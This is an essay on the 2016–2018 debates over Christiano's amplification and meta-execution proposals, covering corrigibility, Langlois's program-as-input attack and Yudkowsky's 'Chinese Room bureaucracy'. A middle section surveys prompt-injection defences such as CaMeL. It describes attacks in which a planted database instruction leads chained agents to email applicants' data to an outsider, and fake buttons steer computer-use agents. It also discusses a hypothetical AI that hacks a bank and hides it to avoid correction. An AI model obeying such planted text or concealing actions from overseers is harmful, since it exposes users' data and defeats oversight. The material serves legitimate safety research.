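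In general, someone who sees only the subquery should have at most a 1/(2N) chance of guessing the original query. When N is 16, each split must discard about five bits of information about the original. Discarding context makes the system less capable, which became a major objection in spring 2018. Christiano was also unhappy with the measure itself: "There's no way that this is the right definition to use". He left finding a better one to later work.

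Christiano found it easier to estimate whether simple queries are safe. He imagined one person inventing a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, or about 200,000 queries a year. Ten people would produce 2 million. Each idea could yield many samples, and people looking for promising attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. He concluded that a team could directly test whether 100 million random queries contain an attack. Christiano would be surprised if the search found one that worked on an overseer who was a thoughtful researcher, briefed on every danger anybody could think of.

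Christiano felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ queries to contain no attack, fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and unsure about the range between. That range is about 27 to 100 bits, so it includes the 40-bit queries in the example. He based the estimate on intuition rather than an actual search for attacks. It also applies only to the person. He acknowledged that training could introduce new flaws into a model that imitates that person, and that security amplification would not remove them.

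### An input that runs as a program

Christiano named two ways in which a group of corrigible members could fail to be corrigible, even if every simple query is safe. Eric Langlois had raised a related problem in his prize-winning comment, arguing that meta-execution might protect each agent but still leave the whole system open to attack.

The framework is Turing complete, so it can in principle run any computer program. One pointer could hold the program's data and another could track the current position in it, while the agents carried out one tiny step at a time. This doesn't prove that every system built this way will run whatever program it receives, but Langlois suspected that any such system flexible enough to answer general questions could. If so, an attacker could send an input that works as a program and make the group produce any output. Each agent would see only a harmless step,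 so the attack would not need to corrupt any of them.

Computer security gives reasons to take this seriously. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an ongoing catalogue of systems that can accidentally run arbitrary programs, warns that almost any sufficiently complex system may have this property unless somebody carefully designs it out. Langlois pointed to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together fragments of a program's existing code instead of adding new code. Limiting computing resources doesn't solve the problem, since a short program can do plenty of harm.

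William Saunders, another participant in the discussions, suggested that any useful system might be Turing complete, and that the best one can hope for might be that malicious inputs are hard to find. In that case, giving each agent a narrow view may make the system less secure overall, even though each part becomes more secure, because agents that see only fragments are less likely to notice what the fragments add up to.

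The objection depends on how the system treats its input. Python can run any program, but a Python script that counts the words in an email doesn't run the email as code. The danger arises when the input can determine what the system does next. A system that works in ordinary language can easily slip from describing an instruction to following it, and an agent asked to "carry out the step at [green]" may have no way to detect that the step came from an attacker.

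Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work." He did not give a reason in the note. The terms "security amplification" and "meta-execution" then mostly dropped out of the discussion. A later commenter searched LessWrong and found a single passing reference to either one in the previous three years.

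### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

People who build AI agents now face prompt injection in practice, and some of their designs resemble meta-execution. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes an assistant that looks for invoices and emails them to an accounting department. If one model reads all the files, instructions in a malicious file can make it send private documents to a stranger. The paper's safer version uses a separate model for each file and lets each model answer only whether its file is an invoice, so at worst a malicious file is mistaken for an invoice.

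In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a more general design that splits the agent in two. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address, ordinary software stores it under a label, and the privileged model can use the label without seeing the address. These labels work much like the pointers in meta-execution.

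CaMeL (2025) takes this further by having the privileged model write a complete Python program, based on the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, before any model reads the untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block tool calls, such as one that would send private data to an unauthorized recipient. Text from outside can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add new steps.

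The comparison with meta-execution is an interpretation, since CaMeL's designers were solving a practical security problem rather than testing Christiano's proposal. But CaMeL meets his condition that a defense should work without knowledge of the flaw, because no one needs to know which words would hijack the planner if it never sees them. It also blocks the most direct form of Langlois's attack, because the input can't write the program. It does this by being stricter than meta-execution, where an agent may open any pointer and decide what to do next based on what it finds.

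In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how well this protects against attacks and what drawbacks it has. One of them, Ilia Shumailov, had also worked on CaMeL. They tested five models in groups where one agent delegates to others, with 949 attacks for each model and setting. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on every agent. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, the success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%.

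On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks without attacks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data and couldn't add a step that turned out to be necessary.

Stronger models also need this protection less, at least against standard attacks. Without CaMeL, only 1.5% of attacks on Fable 5 worked, and none worked on GPT-5.5, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks tailored to the model might succeed more often. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection. This resistance comes from training, so it isn't guaranteed to hold against attacks that nobody has tried.

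Filters that try to recognize malicious text have the same limitation. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter on DeepSeek-v4-Pro stopped every attack from a fixed set but reduced the success rate on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the defense still worked 8.2% of the time. Among designs that isolate the planner, *PlanGuard* (2026) reports no successful attacks on one benchmark. *INFUSE* (2026) found no measurable benefit from a simplified CaMeL-style gate for agents that run shell commands. That result applies only to the simplified version.

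The attacks that survived CaMeL are especially relevant to the dispute. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, to summarize job applications and send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both followed their plans. But the agent in charge pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the details to the outside address.

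The agents together did what the attacker wanted, although none of them broke its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that if a hierarchy has more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, and agents can pass results along freely, some request will let that data shape an agent's plan. They responded by sending data between agents through a separate channel that the planning models can't read. No attack in their tests then succeeded, but the change lowered scores on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. The guarantee still depends on the interpreter tracking data correctly, which is difficult. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a more restricted language, because some of Python's features prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

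Fixed plans have another weakness. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that a malicious text can't add an action to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model give a wrong answer that the plan then relies on. If the plan branches on that answer, the attacker may be able to choose the branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) demonstrates this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, where a fake button can steer the agent down a harmful path already in its plan.

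*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tests a defense called COBRA that also limits which requests an agent may send to each website. In one set of tests, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded when COBRA had no list of the permitted operations on each site, and none did when it had one. The score for useful work under attack fell from 100% without enforcement to 79% with COBRA, mostly because the planner failed to produce a good plan. COBRA could not stop two further attacks because they depended on the meaning of text that the agent was allowed to write. Stopping those attacks requires a judge that reads the text, and that judge can also be misled.

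## Spring 2018: whether helpfulness survives being split into small tasks

By 2017 Christiano's plan had supporters but very little published criticism. Daniel Dewey worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of AI safety research. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017), he judged Christiano's approach of teaching AI systems to reason from human examples more promising than MIRI's mathematical work on how an ideal agent should reason.

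Dai replied that Christiano's plan might look better only because fewer people had examined it. Dai estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's approach, and Christiano seemed to be the only person available to defend it. Some people at MIRI had looked into the plan but hadn't written down their criticisms. Dai worried that each critic had thought of a few objections and decided they weren't so bad, without knowing how many more objections there were. Christiano accepted the basic point but thought his plan was easier to criticize than MIRI's because it was more concrete. He expected many of its problems to come up in MIRI's approach too.

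### A prize for objections

In March 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his plan was doomed. According to *Prize for probable problems*, entrants had until April 20 to post a link and could submit work they had already published. Christiano did not promise that his choice of winners would be defensible.

Christiano already knew of plenty of possible problems, so he wanted entries to describe a problem, consider the natural ways of fixing it, and show why they all fail. Entries could be informal. They could also involve strange situations, because he hoped to find a method that worked even under very pessimistic assumptions. He doubted that a mathematical proof would be convincing on its own, since so much depends on how its author formalizes the problem. When a reader asked for examples in the prize thread, Christiano cited one of the reader's own earlier comments,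 which had forced him to lower his goals for security amplification.

Besides the prizes for Dai and Langlois, Christiano awarded $2,000 to William Saunders, whose entry he classed as a clarification rather than a new objection. Christiano said the contest had helped him clarify his thinking and shown him where he needed to explain his research better.

The announcement also listed obstacles that he thought might make the plan fail. One was that some important parts of human thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person, yet impossible to split up safely. Dai argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that knowing how to be helpful is probably one of those parts.

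### The translator's problem

Dai's argument builds on an example about translation. A fluent translator can translate a French sentence into English without being able to explain how. The skill comes from long experience with both languages, and the translator can use it only when shown a sentence. If each person may see only a word or two, nobody can use what they know about whole sentences. Written instructions won't replace this knowledge, because the translator can't put it into words.

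Christiano had accepted this in his post on universality and security amplification. He proposed to keep splitting tasks and give up some abilities. The translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the agent might know no French and could only suggest a dictionary. In effect, an "impoverished overseer" who could respond only to the billion most common queries would replace the original person.

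He hoped that this impoverished overseer would still be universal. A group can be universal without keeping every skill its members started with. A group that no longer knew French could relearn it from books or French speakers if it had a good policy for using those sources. Distillation could then add the relearned knowledge to the model.

Dai extended the problem to helpfulness. Before splitting up a request, a person has to work out what it means and what the user would want. Dai described trying to be helpful as building a picture of the user from all available information, using it to interpret the request, and trying to balance the request, the user's values and, above all, keeping the user in control. Much of this depends on background knowledge and judgment that people can't inspect in themselves. Like the translator's skill, they may work only when a person sees the whole request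 in context.

Ambiguity makes this worse, because people with a shallow understanding of a language often don't notice that a sentence has a second meaning. An overseer who sees only fragments would therefore take requests too literally without knowing it.

People who see large pieces of a task can use everything they know about being helpful, but a misleading argument might corrupt their judgment, and the model would learn from the corrupted judgment. Showing them only small pieces protects them from such arguments, but the model then learns only a crude idea of what being helpful involves.

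### High and low bandwidth

Saunders named the two options in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each task and can look at as much of the input as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can look at only a limited set of inputs and passes along anything else unseen.

Saunders worked out how little a person would see if the set held between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ inputs, the range in which Christiano was unsure about safety. The person would see two to seven arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or 10 to 38 words of typical English, which is more predictable. In a picture, they would see 6 to 24 pixels in 16 shades of gray.

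With so few possible inputs, one could record a person's response to each and use the resulting table instead of the person. At 30 seconds per response, 500 people could fill in a table of 10⁸ entries in about a year. A table of 10³⁰ entries would be impossible to fill in, but the same argument applies. A low-bandwidth overseer can therefore accomplish only tasks that repeated lookups in such a table could accomplish.

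Saunders concluded that a low-bandwidth system learns an explicit method of reasoning that people must work out first, rather than learning to reason from people directly. They need to know in advance how to split up tasks without losing sight of the user's interests, which requires a much clearer definition of corrigibility than anyone had. They may even need a procedure for answering hard philosophical questions. A high-bandwidth overseer could handle more of this with ordinary judgment as questions came up.

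Another advantage of high bandwidth was that some version of it seemed possible to build right away. But a single corrupted copy could corrupt the others, and a bigger group is more likely to contain a corrupted copy. A commenter in the prize thread feared that the high-bandwidth version would look safe enough that people would be tempted to use it before anyone had solved the problem.

Saunders warned that readers might find the high-bandwidth version plausible and then be further reassured by Christiano's optimism, which was mainly about the low-bandwidth version. Saunders had made roughly this mistake and ended up more nervous about the plan.

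### Relearning what was lost

Dai expected Christiano to give the same answer for helpfulness as for translation, that the amplified system could learn from outside sources what its members no longer knew. Dai had two objections. First, the early agents would contribute little except the ability to carry out simple instructions literally, so it was unclear why anyone should build such a system instead of using machine learning to learn about helpfulness directly. Second, outside sources bring back the original dilemma. To learn from people, the system has to expose them either to large pieces, which might corrupt them too, or to small pieces, in which case it again misses most of what they know.

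Christiano responded to the first objection by arguing that people who see only small inputs can still do much more than a hand-written program. More importantly, he argued, somebody might know a method that works but is exponentially slow, and amplification could make it fast enough to compete. Dai noted that such a method wouldn't need a human overseer. Christiano didn't dispute this. He thought that if amplification worked, there was about a 50% chance that it would start from an explicit method that people understood.

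He had conceded part of the second objection in advance. Learning from outside sources still involves weighing benefits against risks, but he thought that problem might at least be separated from the problem of training the agent. That would be useful if the system could put off the riskiest learning until it was more capable. But it would have to rely on its limited understanding up to that point to decide which sources to trust.

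The two also disagreed about how much a group could do by splitting work into small tasks. Dai saw no way for the group to match a good machine translator unless people acted as "human transistors", performing tiny mechanical steps and ignoring everything they knew about language. Christiano thought people could do better. To find the meaning of a sentence, a person would divide it in two at every possible place, ask other people for the likely meanings of each half, and ask which meanings fit together. The others would divide their halves in the same way. Each person would handle short descriptions of meaning, with pointers in place of the details.

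Dai proposed testing this on a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. It could mean that some of these children were unable to sit still, or that they generally tended not to. Christiano's procedure led to the first meaning. He said that finding the second would require going much deeper, and he wasn't sure it was possible without searching a very large database or deliberately checking similar meanings. This was the kind of failure Dai had predicted, though one example can't settle much.

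Mistakes would also be hard to trace. If a customer complains about a neural network's translation, the training process automatically works out which connections to adjust. A programmer debugging ordinary translation software can notice that an intermediate result makes no sense. Dai doubted that the group could do either, because no member sees enough of the sentence to judge. Another participant suggested designing the tree so that errors were easy to trace, but the tree could be exponentially large.

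Saunders quotes some evidence Christiano had from a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and support this with simpler claims, such as that the edges of the left ear meet at a 60-degree angle. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge can look at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as a strong sign that amplification could classify images by following the same steps in reverse.

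The cat debate is weaker evidence about helpfulness. A debater who already recognizes the cat knows which features to point out, but a low-bandwidth group has to find them. The debate also ends in a fact that anyone can check, and it is hard to think of an equally small fact that would settle whether a plan respects someone's wishes.

A group that can rebuild a lost skill may still take too long to compete. In 2018, machine translators learned from pairs of sentences and could not apply linguistics, whereas Christiano's procedure relied on linguistics. Dai pointed out that a system that needed linguistics first might fall behind one that could learn to translate directly. Christiano agreed that this was a general limitation of amplification. Language models have since learned both skills largely from the same text, so the example is dated, but other skills may still be harder to learn through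 explicit theory than directly.

In the prize thread, a commenter suggested that the scheme might lose to a less cautious version that split tasks into larger pieces. Christiano replied that he was trying to match particular techniques, such as the reinforcement learning behind AlphaZero. Copying human expertise raised different problems, and he didn't think all of them had clean answers.

### Hacking a bank by mistake

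Saunders suggested that people discussing Dai's post were using "corrigibility" in two senses. "Intent corrigibility" means that a system doesn't deliberately aim at bad outcomes. "Consequence corrigibility" means that it is competent enough for its actions to leave people in control. Saunders thought the plan required a guarantee of intent corrigibility even in the worst case, but that good average performance would have to be enough for consequence corrigibility, since no agent with limited abilities can avoid every mistake.

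Dai tested the distinction with an example in which a user asks an AI to make money and it hacks into a bank undetected, not knowing that the user would consider this wrong. Christiano said this was a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it, or if it cut back on the usual ways of getting feedback. Those failures require the AI to actively work against the user, so he thought they would be easier to rule out. He also expected a competent AI to avoid this particular mistake.

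Saunders also broadly supported the distinction but drew the line differently, even in the simple bank case. In Saunders's view, the AI had formed a rough model of the user's morals and then pursued it too hard, without asking any questions. Saunders considered this a failure of intent, because an AI can know that such models are unreliable without knowing what the user thinks about banks. As an example of a failure of competence, Saunders imagined a user who doesn't mind the hacking but doesn't want to go to jail, and an AI that underestimates the police.

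The exchange did clear up a misunderstanding. Dai had assumed that a corrigible AI must understand its user about as well as a typical person would, which was a natural reading of Christiano's earlier list. That list included helping people to make better decisions and to stay in control of their resources. Christiano had meant only that the AI helps with these things as well as it can. He called Dai's post a reasonable response to what he had published, and a "reasonable but not decisive objection" to his current plan. Dai added a note to the post saying that it used "corrigible" differently from Christiano. Their conversation also led Christiano to write his clarification of "alignment" later that year.

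With the narrower meaning, Christiano could agree that a small set of simple queries would never be enough to detect ambiguities reliably. He hoped to find a starting point that wouldn't start working against the user as it was amplified, and would get better at understanding the user along the way. Dai had no strong intuition about whether that was possible. But until the system improved, it would have to refuse most requests or keep making mistakes like the one with the bank, and Dai doubted that most people would call such a system aligned.

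### The basin of attraction

Christiano thought such mistakes were tolerable because a corrigible AI would help people fix them. Dewey quotes an early version of the argument, which says that an AI needs only a very vague understanding of people to guess that its user doesn't want to be killed. If its idea of the user's wishes is wrong but close, it will still ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating the answer. The right behavior is therefore surrounded by a "massive crater" of behaviors that are good enough, all of which eventually lead to the same outcome.

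In *Corrigibility*, which calls the crater a "basin of attraction", Christiano argued that an AI that accepts correction only because doing so serves values it shares with people has a reason to resist if its version of those values is slightly off. An AI that turns itself off because its overseer wants it to has no such reason, even if it is wrong about much else. He also expected this deference to become easier to learn as AI improved, because recognizing that a plan would mislead somebody should be easier than coming up with the plan. Yudkowsky doubted that learned deference could be relied on in more capable AI.

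Christiano acknowledged that some small changes to an AI could still push it out of the basin. He also accepted that learned corrigibility does not protect against failures in the learning itself.

In his replies to Dai, he set out a plan with three steps:

1. reliably avoid incorrigible behavior;
2. determine whether, and in what sense, this creates a basin of attraction;
3. make the AI competent enough to be in the basin.

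He thought Dai's objection applied mostly to the third step, and that hacking a bank was not nearly serious enough to push an AI out of the basin. But the third step requires a lot, because an AI can repair its own faults only if it notices them or at least notices when it should ask. Christiano said that a system could admit ignorance or leave a question to people. Dai answered that it would need good judgment to know when to do this, and that people who had improvised a way of learning someone's values might not know where it stopped working.

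Another commenter, zhukeepa, feared that a well-meaning AI would fail to recognize which decisions were important, and might sign a binding agreement that its user would later regret. Christiano replied that it takes little wisdom to see that an agreement constraining all of one's future behavior is important, even if judging the agreement takes a lot. He thought zhukeepa was imagining an AI that was very smart in some ways and implausibly dumb in others. Dai didn't find this implausible, since splitting up tasks might work much better for some abilities than for others. If understanding people lagged behind, the AI could become powerful before it was any good at repairing itself.

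There is still little direct evidence about the basin. The researcher Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to resist correction. According to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks or training runs, has followed.

### Whether there is a middle

Dai's argument would refute the scheme if every piece small enough to be safe were too small to teach helpfulness. Nobody knew how small a piece had to be for safety or how large it had to be to teach helpfulness. At the upper end of Christiano's range, a person could read a short request in full, but not the background about the user that Dai considered necessary. Saunders was unsure whether any middle setting would keep the system both safe enough and capable enough.

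The argument also falls short of what the prize asked for. Dai showed that the most natural fix, learning from outside sources, brings back the same problem. But he concluded only that he saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely, so a better method might still exist.

This is a strong argument against learning the whole of helpfulness from small pieces, and Christiano didn't really dispute it. His remaining plan still depended on small pieces being enough to teach an AI not to work against its user, and on the AI learning the rest before its mistakes became too serious. He hadn't shown either. He later gave up on meta-execution as a complete solution, after which the low-bandwidth version had no worked-out procedure.

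The CaMeL experiments described in the previous section showed a similar tradeoff. The design stopped nearly all attacks, but ability fell substantially, though it did not collapse. However, the maintenance tasks measured the agents' competence, not whether they understood what their users wanted.

CaMeL also lets the planner read the user's whole request, however long it is. This avoids much of Dai's problem, because the planner can use everything it has learned about interpreting requests. CaMeL's protection wouldn't have been enough for Christiano, who also wanted to guard against harmful ideas that come from the user's own question or arise by chance within the group.

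## May 2018: Yudkowsky's argument that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole

Dai doubted that people who see only small pieces of a task can teach an AI to be helpful. Yudkowsky argued that even perfectly helpful people could not steer their group toward good ends if none of them understood what the group was doing.

Yudkowsky set out this argument on March 16, 2018, in a summary of his views on Christiano's approach. Christiano inserted replies between the paragraphs, and MIRI (2018) published the result, nearly unedited, on its blog on May 19. It appeared on LessWrong as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). Yudkowsky warned that his criticisms might rest on a misunderstanding of the plan.

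Yudkowsky couldn't find a single version of the plan that survived every objection, and Christiano's answer to one often seemed to make another worse. For example, Yudkowsky thought a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. But each simulated person could work for only a day, because nobody could collect enough training examples if each one took a month. As Yudkowsky understood it, a realistic version would also start with agents less able than an average person. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

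Christiano largely accepted this account of the difficulties. He thought other approaches to alignment would face them too, and he didn't see why Yudkowsky seemed to consider them about as hard as solving alignment from scratch.

### The Chinese Room bureaucracy

Yudkowsky's first argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent's good intentions guide only the things that the agent understands.
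2. A group can understand something that none of its members understands.
3. By default, then, the members' good intentions do not guide what the group does with that understanding.

The second premise draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room with a set of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that make sense to them. Searle argued that the man does not understand Chinese, so a computer that followed the same rules wouldn't either. Yudkowsky thought that the man, the rules and the paperwork together could understand Chinese even though the man did not.

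On this view, Searle wrongly assumed that a whole must lack whatever its parts lack. Someone who assumes that a group must mean well because its members do makes the same mistake in reverse. Suppose Searle's Chinese room orders dinner from a menu written in Chinese. The taste in food of the man inside doesn't affect the order, because he doesn't know he is ordering.

In an earlier conversation, Yudkowsky had asked Christiano what the large group of agents would look like in practice before training compressed it into one model. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around other people's phone numbers, none of whom understand the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano found the name amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

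If the workers are all good people and together carry out the steps of a computer program, their goodness doesn't make the program good. Yudkowsky also considered letting them depart from the rules when they thought it right. This doesn't help, because someone who sees only a few symbols can't tell whether changing one would prevent harm or cause it. Langlois's attack on meta-execution exploited the same weakness, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require an attacker.

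Alex Zhu, the commenter zhukeepa of the previous section, wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. Zhu gives a more ordinary example, in which a user wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes to increase the number of views, and another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, does so by counting each view three times. The attack on three CaMeL-protected agents had a similar form.

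These failures are milder than the one Yudkowsky had in mind. Anyone who knew about both the revenue and the counting would have spotted the problem, so better communication within the group could fix it. But in the bureaucracy, the group may understand things that no member could learn in a day.

### A task without a metaphor

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something such a group could never do. Yudkowsky's example was inventing Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks.

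Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce its errors. The simplest methods use only the slope, which shows what small changes would reduce the error fastest. More sophisticated methods also use the curvature, or how the slope changes as the weights change, to decide how far to adjust them. The full table of the curvature, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, so a million weights need a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization calculates the curvature's effect in particular directions without writing out the table.

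Yudkowsky imagined copies of an agent that starts out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of its one day. He asked how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimization. He acknowledged that the method had gone out of use, but he chose it because it has no simple metaphor. Acceleration gives people a rough idea of a second derivative even if they have never studied calculus. Yudkowsky knew of no comparable metaphor that would explain Hessian-free optimization well enough to design with it. Even if one existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

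Yudkowsky ruled out in advance the answer that the agents could act as the parts of a computer running an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program able to reason about as wide a range of subjects as people can. He compared an agent in this position to an immortal dog trained to operate the computer. The program would do the inventing, and its aims would matter instead of the agents'.

Christiano therefore had to show that the agents could do the work and collectively understand it. He considered calculus a favorable case because people can distribute anything they can formalize. He thought that a mathematician's intuition is mostly a faster way to reach conclusions that formal steps would also reach, and that amplification is good at replacing fast judgment with many slow steps.

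This answers the question about ability better than the one about alignment. A worker can check that one line of algebra follows from another without knowing what the calculation is for. Christiano acknowledged that the discussion then turned to whether a group that handles a theory only formally could tell if the theory was secretly working toward some goal.

He wanted to settle the question of ability by having people try simpler tasks. Shah, who summarized the exchange in his newsletter, had a weak intuition that many important tasks can't easily be split up, but he expected experiments to provide an answer.

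### Go without a score

Yudkowsky also questioned the comparison with AlphaGo. He agreed that AlphaGo's loop works but attributed the system's alignment to the exact definition of winning, which anchors the search.

For contrast, he imagined a recurrent network, which feeds its internal state back into itself, playing Go. More repetitions improve its move, up to a point. Somebody trains a second network to predict directly the state that the first would reach after 100 repetitions. The first network then starts from that state and runs for another 200 repetitions, and the second learns to predict the result. One might expect the combination to keep getting better at Go, since winning was the original network's goal.

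Yudkowsky argued that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole. In the example of a game-playing network, the original network by assumption can't improve forever, and the training procedure never uses the results of games to check whether play has improved. If the network's evaluations of positions settle on wrong values, further rounds of training will only make it reach those values faster.

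Amplification has no outside score either, so the group must rely on whatever opinions its members eventually reach. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification can work only if the agent it starts with could become very smart by thinking for long enough.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time.

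Zhu supported this with a rough calculation. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that someone 20 points lower needs 100 years to make as much progress as the smarter person makes in one. Dropping 60 points, to an IQ of 120, then multiplies the time by a million, to 2 billion years. An unlimited tree of people could supply that much thinking.

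The calculation assumes that a slower thinker can always make up the difference with time. According to Zhu, Christiano thought this fails below some level of intelligence: he believed that most people above that level can reason about anything given enough time, but that chimpanzees can't. The calculation also describes one person who keeps learning for 2 billion years. The workers in Yudkowsky's bureaucracy start over every morning, so it matters a great deal how much they can pass on.

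### Optimization pressure

Christiano's main reply was that he had never relied on the rule that aligned parts make an aligned whole. "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens," he wrote. He attributed it to specific optimization pressures, meaning processes within a system that push its behavior toward some target.

Suppose a group generates a million transit plans at random and keeps the one its members rate highest. This creates pressure toward plans that look good to the members, including plans that mislead them. The pressure is much weaker if the members build one plan by working out what riders need and what each route would cost. Christiano wanted to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat.

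In this reply, Christiano asked where a harmful goal would come from, instead of answering Yudkowsky's question about how the members' good intentions would reach the whole group. A group that understands things its members don't may still have no goal of its own. It may only make mistakes, which do not count as misalignment under Christiano's definition.

But a group might need harmful optimization to become capable. Yudkowsky suggested that a large enough group might run something like an evolutionary search for whatever its members approve of. He expected a search much smarter than the members to find ways of manipulating them. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and that "then we're back to square one." He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can split up mental work. Whether such a search would arise inside the group became a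 separate dispute.

Shah's newsletter summarized Christiano's reply as saying that there is no pressure to be unaligned. A commenter objected that there obviously is, since conflicts of interest arise even when people delegate work to each other. Christiano answered that removing the pressure was a goal, and that he had not claimed to have achieved it. He also thought the comparison was unfair, because evolution has given humans many aims of their own. That raises a difficulty for amplification, which begins by imitating a human.

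The bureaucracy is a group of good people carrying out a bad program, and one such case is enough to refute the claim that good members always make a good group. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to agree, and he did. The example does not show that every group capable of advanced work will be like the bureaucracy.

A commenter who signed as Eli used companies to make this point, since they achieve things that no employee could and are usually only moderately misaligned. Their executives don't know the details, but they have a fairly good idea of the whole and rely on managers to watch each department. Eli concluded that some arrangements of agents would imitate an unaligned superintelligence and others would not, particularly if those at the top had a broad view of the plan. However, executives can spend years learning their business, while a person at the top of Christiano's tree has one day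 and depends on what the others can explain in that time.

To show that no suitable arrangement exists, Yudkowsky would also need the premise that nobody can divide the understanding behind advanced work into parts that individual people can grasp. His Hessian-free example makes that premise plausible but doesn't prove it.

His first premise is also too strong if taken literally. A patient who doesn't understand surgery can still influence an operation by choosing a good surgeon and asking for a second opinion. This works because the surgeon understands the operation and the patient has reason to trust the surgeon, but in the bureaucracy no individual has the relevant understanding. Yudkowsky asked Christiano for a narrower assumption that was true and could support the system's alignment. The absence of harmful optimization might be such an assumption, but according to Zhu's FAQ, how to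 make aligned agents more capable without introducing misaligned behavior was still an open question.

### Human transistors

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post developed the argument with a harder task, working out how to copy a human mind into a computer and run it at 10,000 times normal speed. The commenter argued that however a group divides this problem, solving it takes at least the equivalent of a year's thought by a competent scientist, with new discoveries building on earlier ones. People with little time can't hold all this in their heads, so they would have to act as "human transistors", Dai's phrase about translation, in a virtual machine that did the thinking. Since nobody knows how to make such a machine safe, they would have to refuse to run it or accept the danger.

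Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week in turn, really couldn't match one scientist thinking for a year. The commenter conceded that they probably could, and that large teams of this kind could plausibly reproduce any human intellectual progress.

The commenter was more skeptical about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each, although they would have about 10,000 times as much thinking time in total. The commenter thought that even ten million of them, with 190 years between them, couldn't match one scientist with a week unless they acted as transistors.

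The difference is the time it takes to catch up. The commenter guessed that a scientist might need a day or two to learn what others had discovered, which leaves most of a week for new work. Someone with ten minutes runs out of time before reaching anything new, and adding more people doesn't help. But even a week may not be enough if knowledge keeps growing. Another commenter could easily imagine a scientist spending the whole week catching up and then vanishing, leaving a successor to do the same.

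Christiano's usual figure of one day falls between the length the first commenter accepted and the length they rejected. The commenter hadn't thought carefully about where the limit was, so the two may have disagreed less about the high-bandwidth version of the plan than about the low-bandwidth one.

Christiano replied that nobody would need to learn everything, because a group can divide knowledge as well as work. A theory might describe reality as the only thing that satisfies two constraints, with one person responsible for each constraint. Others could refer to the theory without knowing what either constraint was, much as agents use pointers in meta-execution. He asked for an example of something people can do with knowledge in their heads that a group can't do with that knowledge spread across its members.

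He considered two candidates himself. One was a skill that a person has learned but can't explain, like the translator's. He was willing to give up such skills and relearn them. The other was creative insight. A group could replace insight by trying enormous numbers of ideas and checking each one, but this search might turn up an idea that fools the checkers. Safety would then depend on whether the group could check ideas securely in small steps. Christiano thought checking ideas was easier than coming up with them, but he left open whether a group could do it securely enough.

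### Moving the problem into the organization

The commenter who described the vanishing scientist had a more general complaint. If a group plays a game by tree search, each member looks at one position, decides which continuations to ask other members about, and reports a result. As long as the members do their jobs faithfully, their values make no difference to the move. The quality of the move depends on whether tree search was the right method and how well the group evaluates the final positions. The commenter thought that Christiano was just "passing the alignment buck" to the method of combining the work, and that finding a safe method looked as hard as the original problem.

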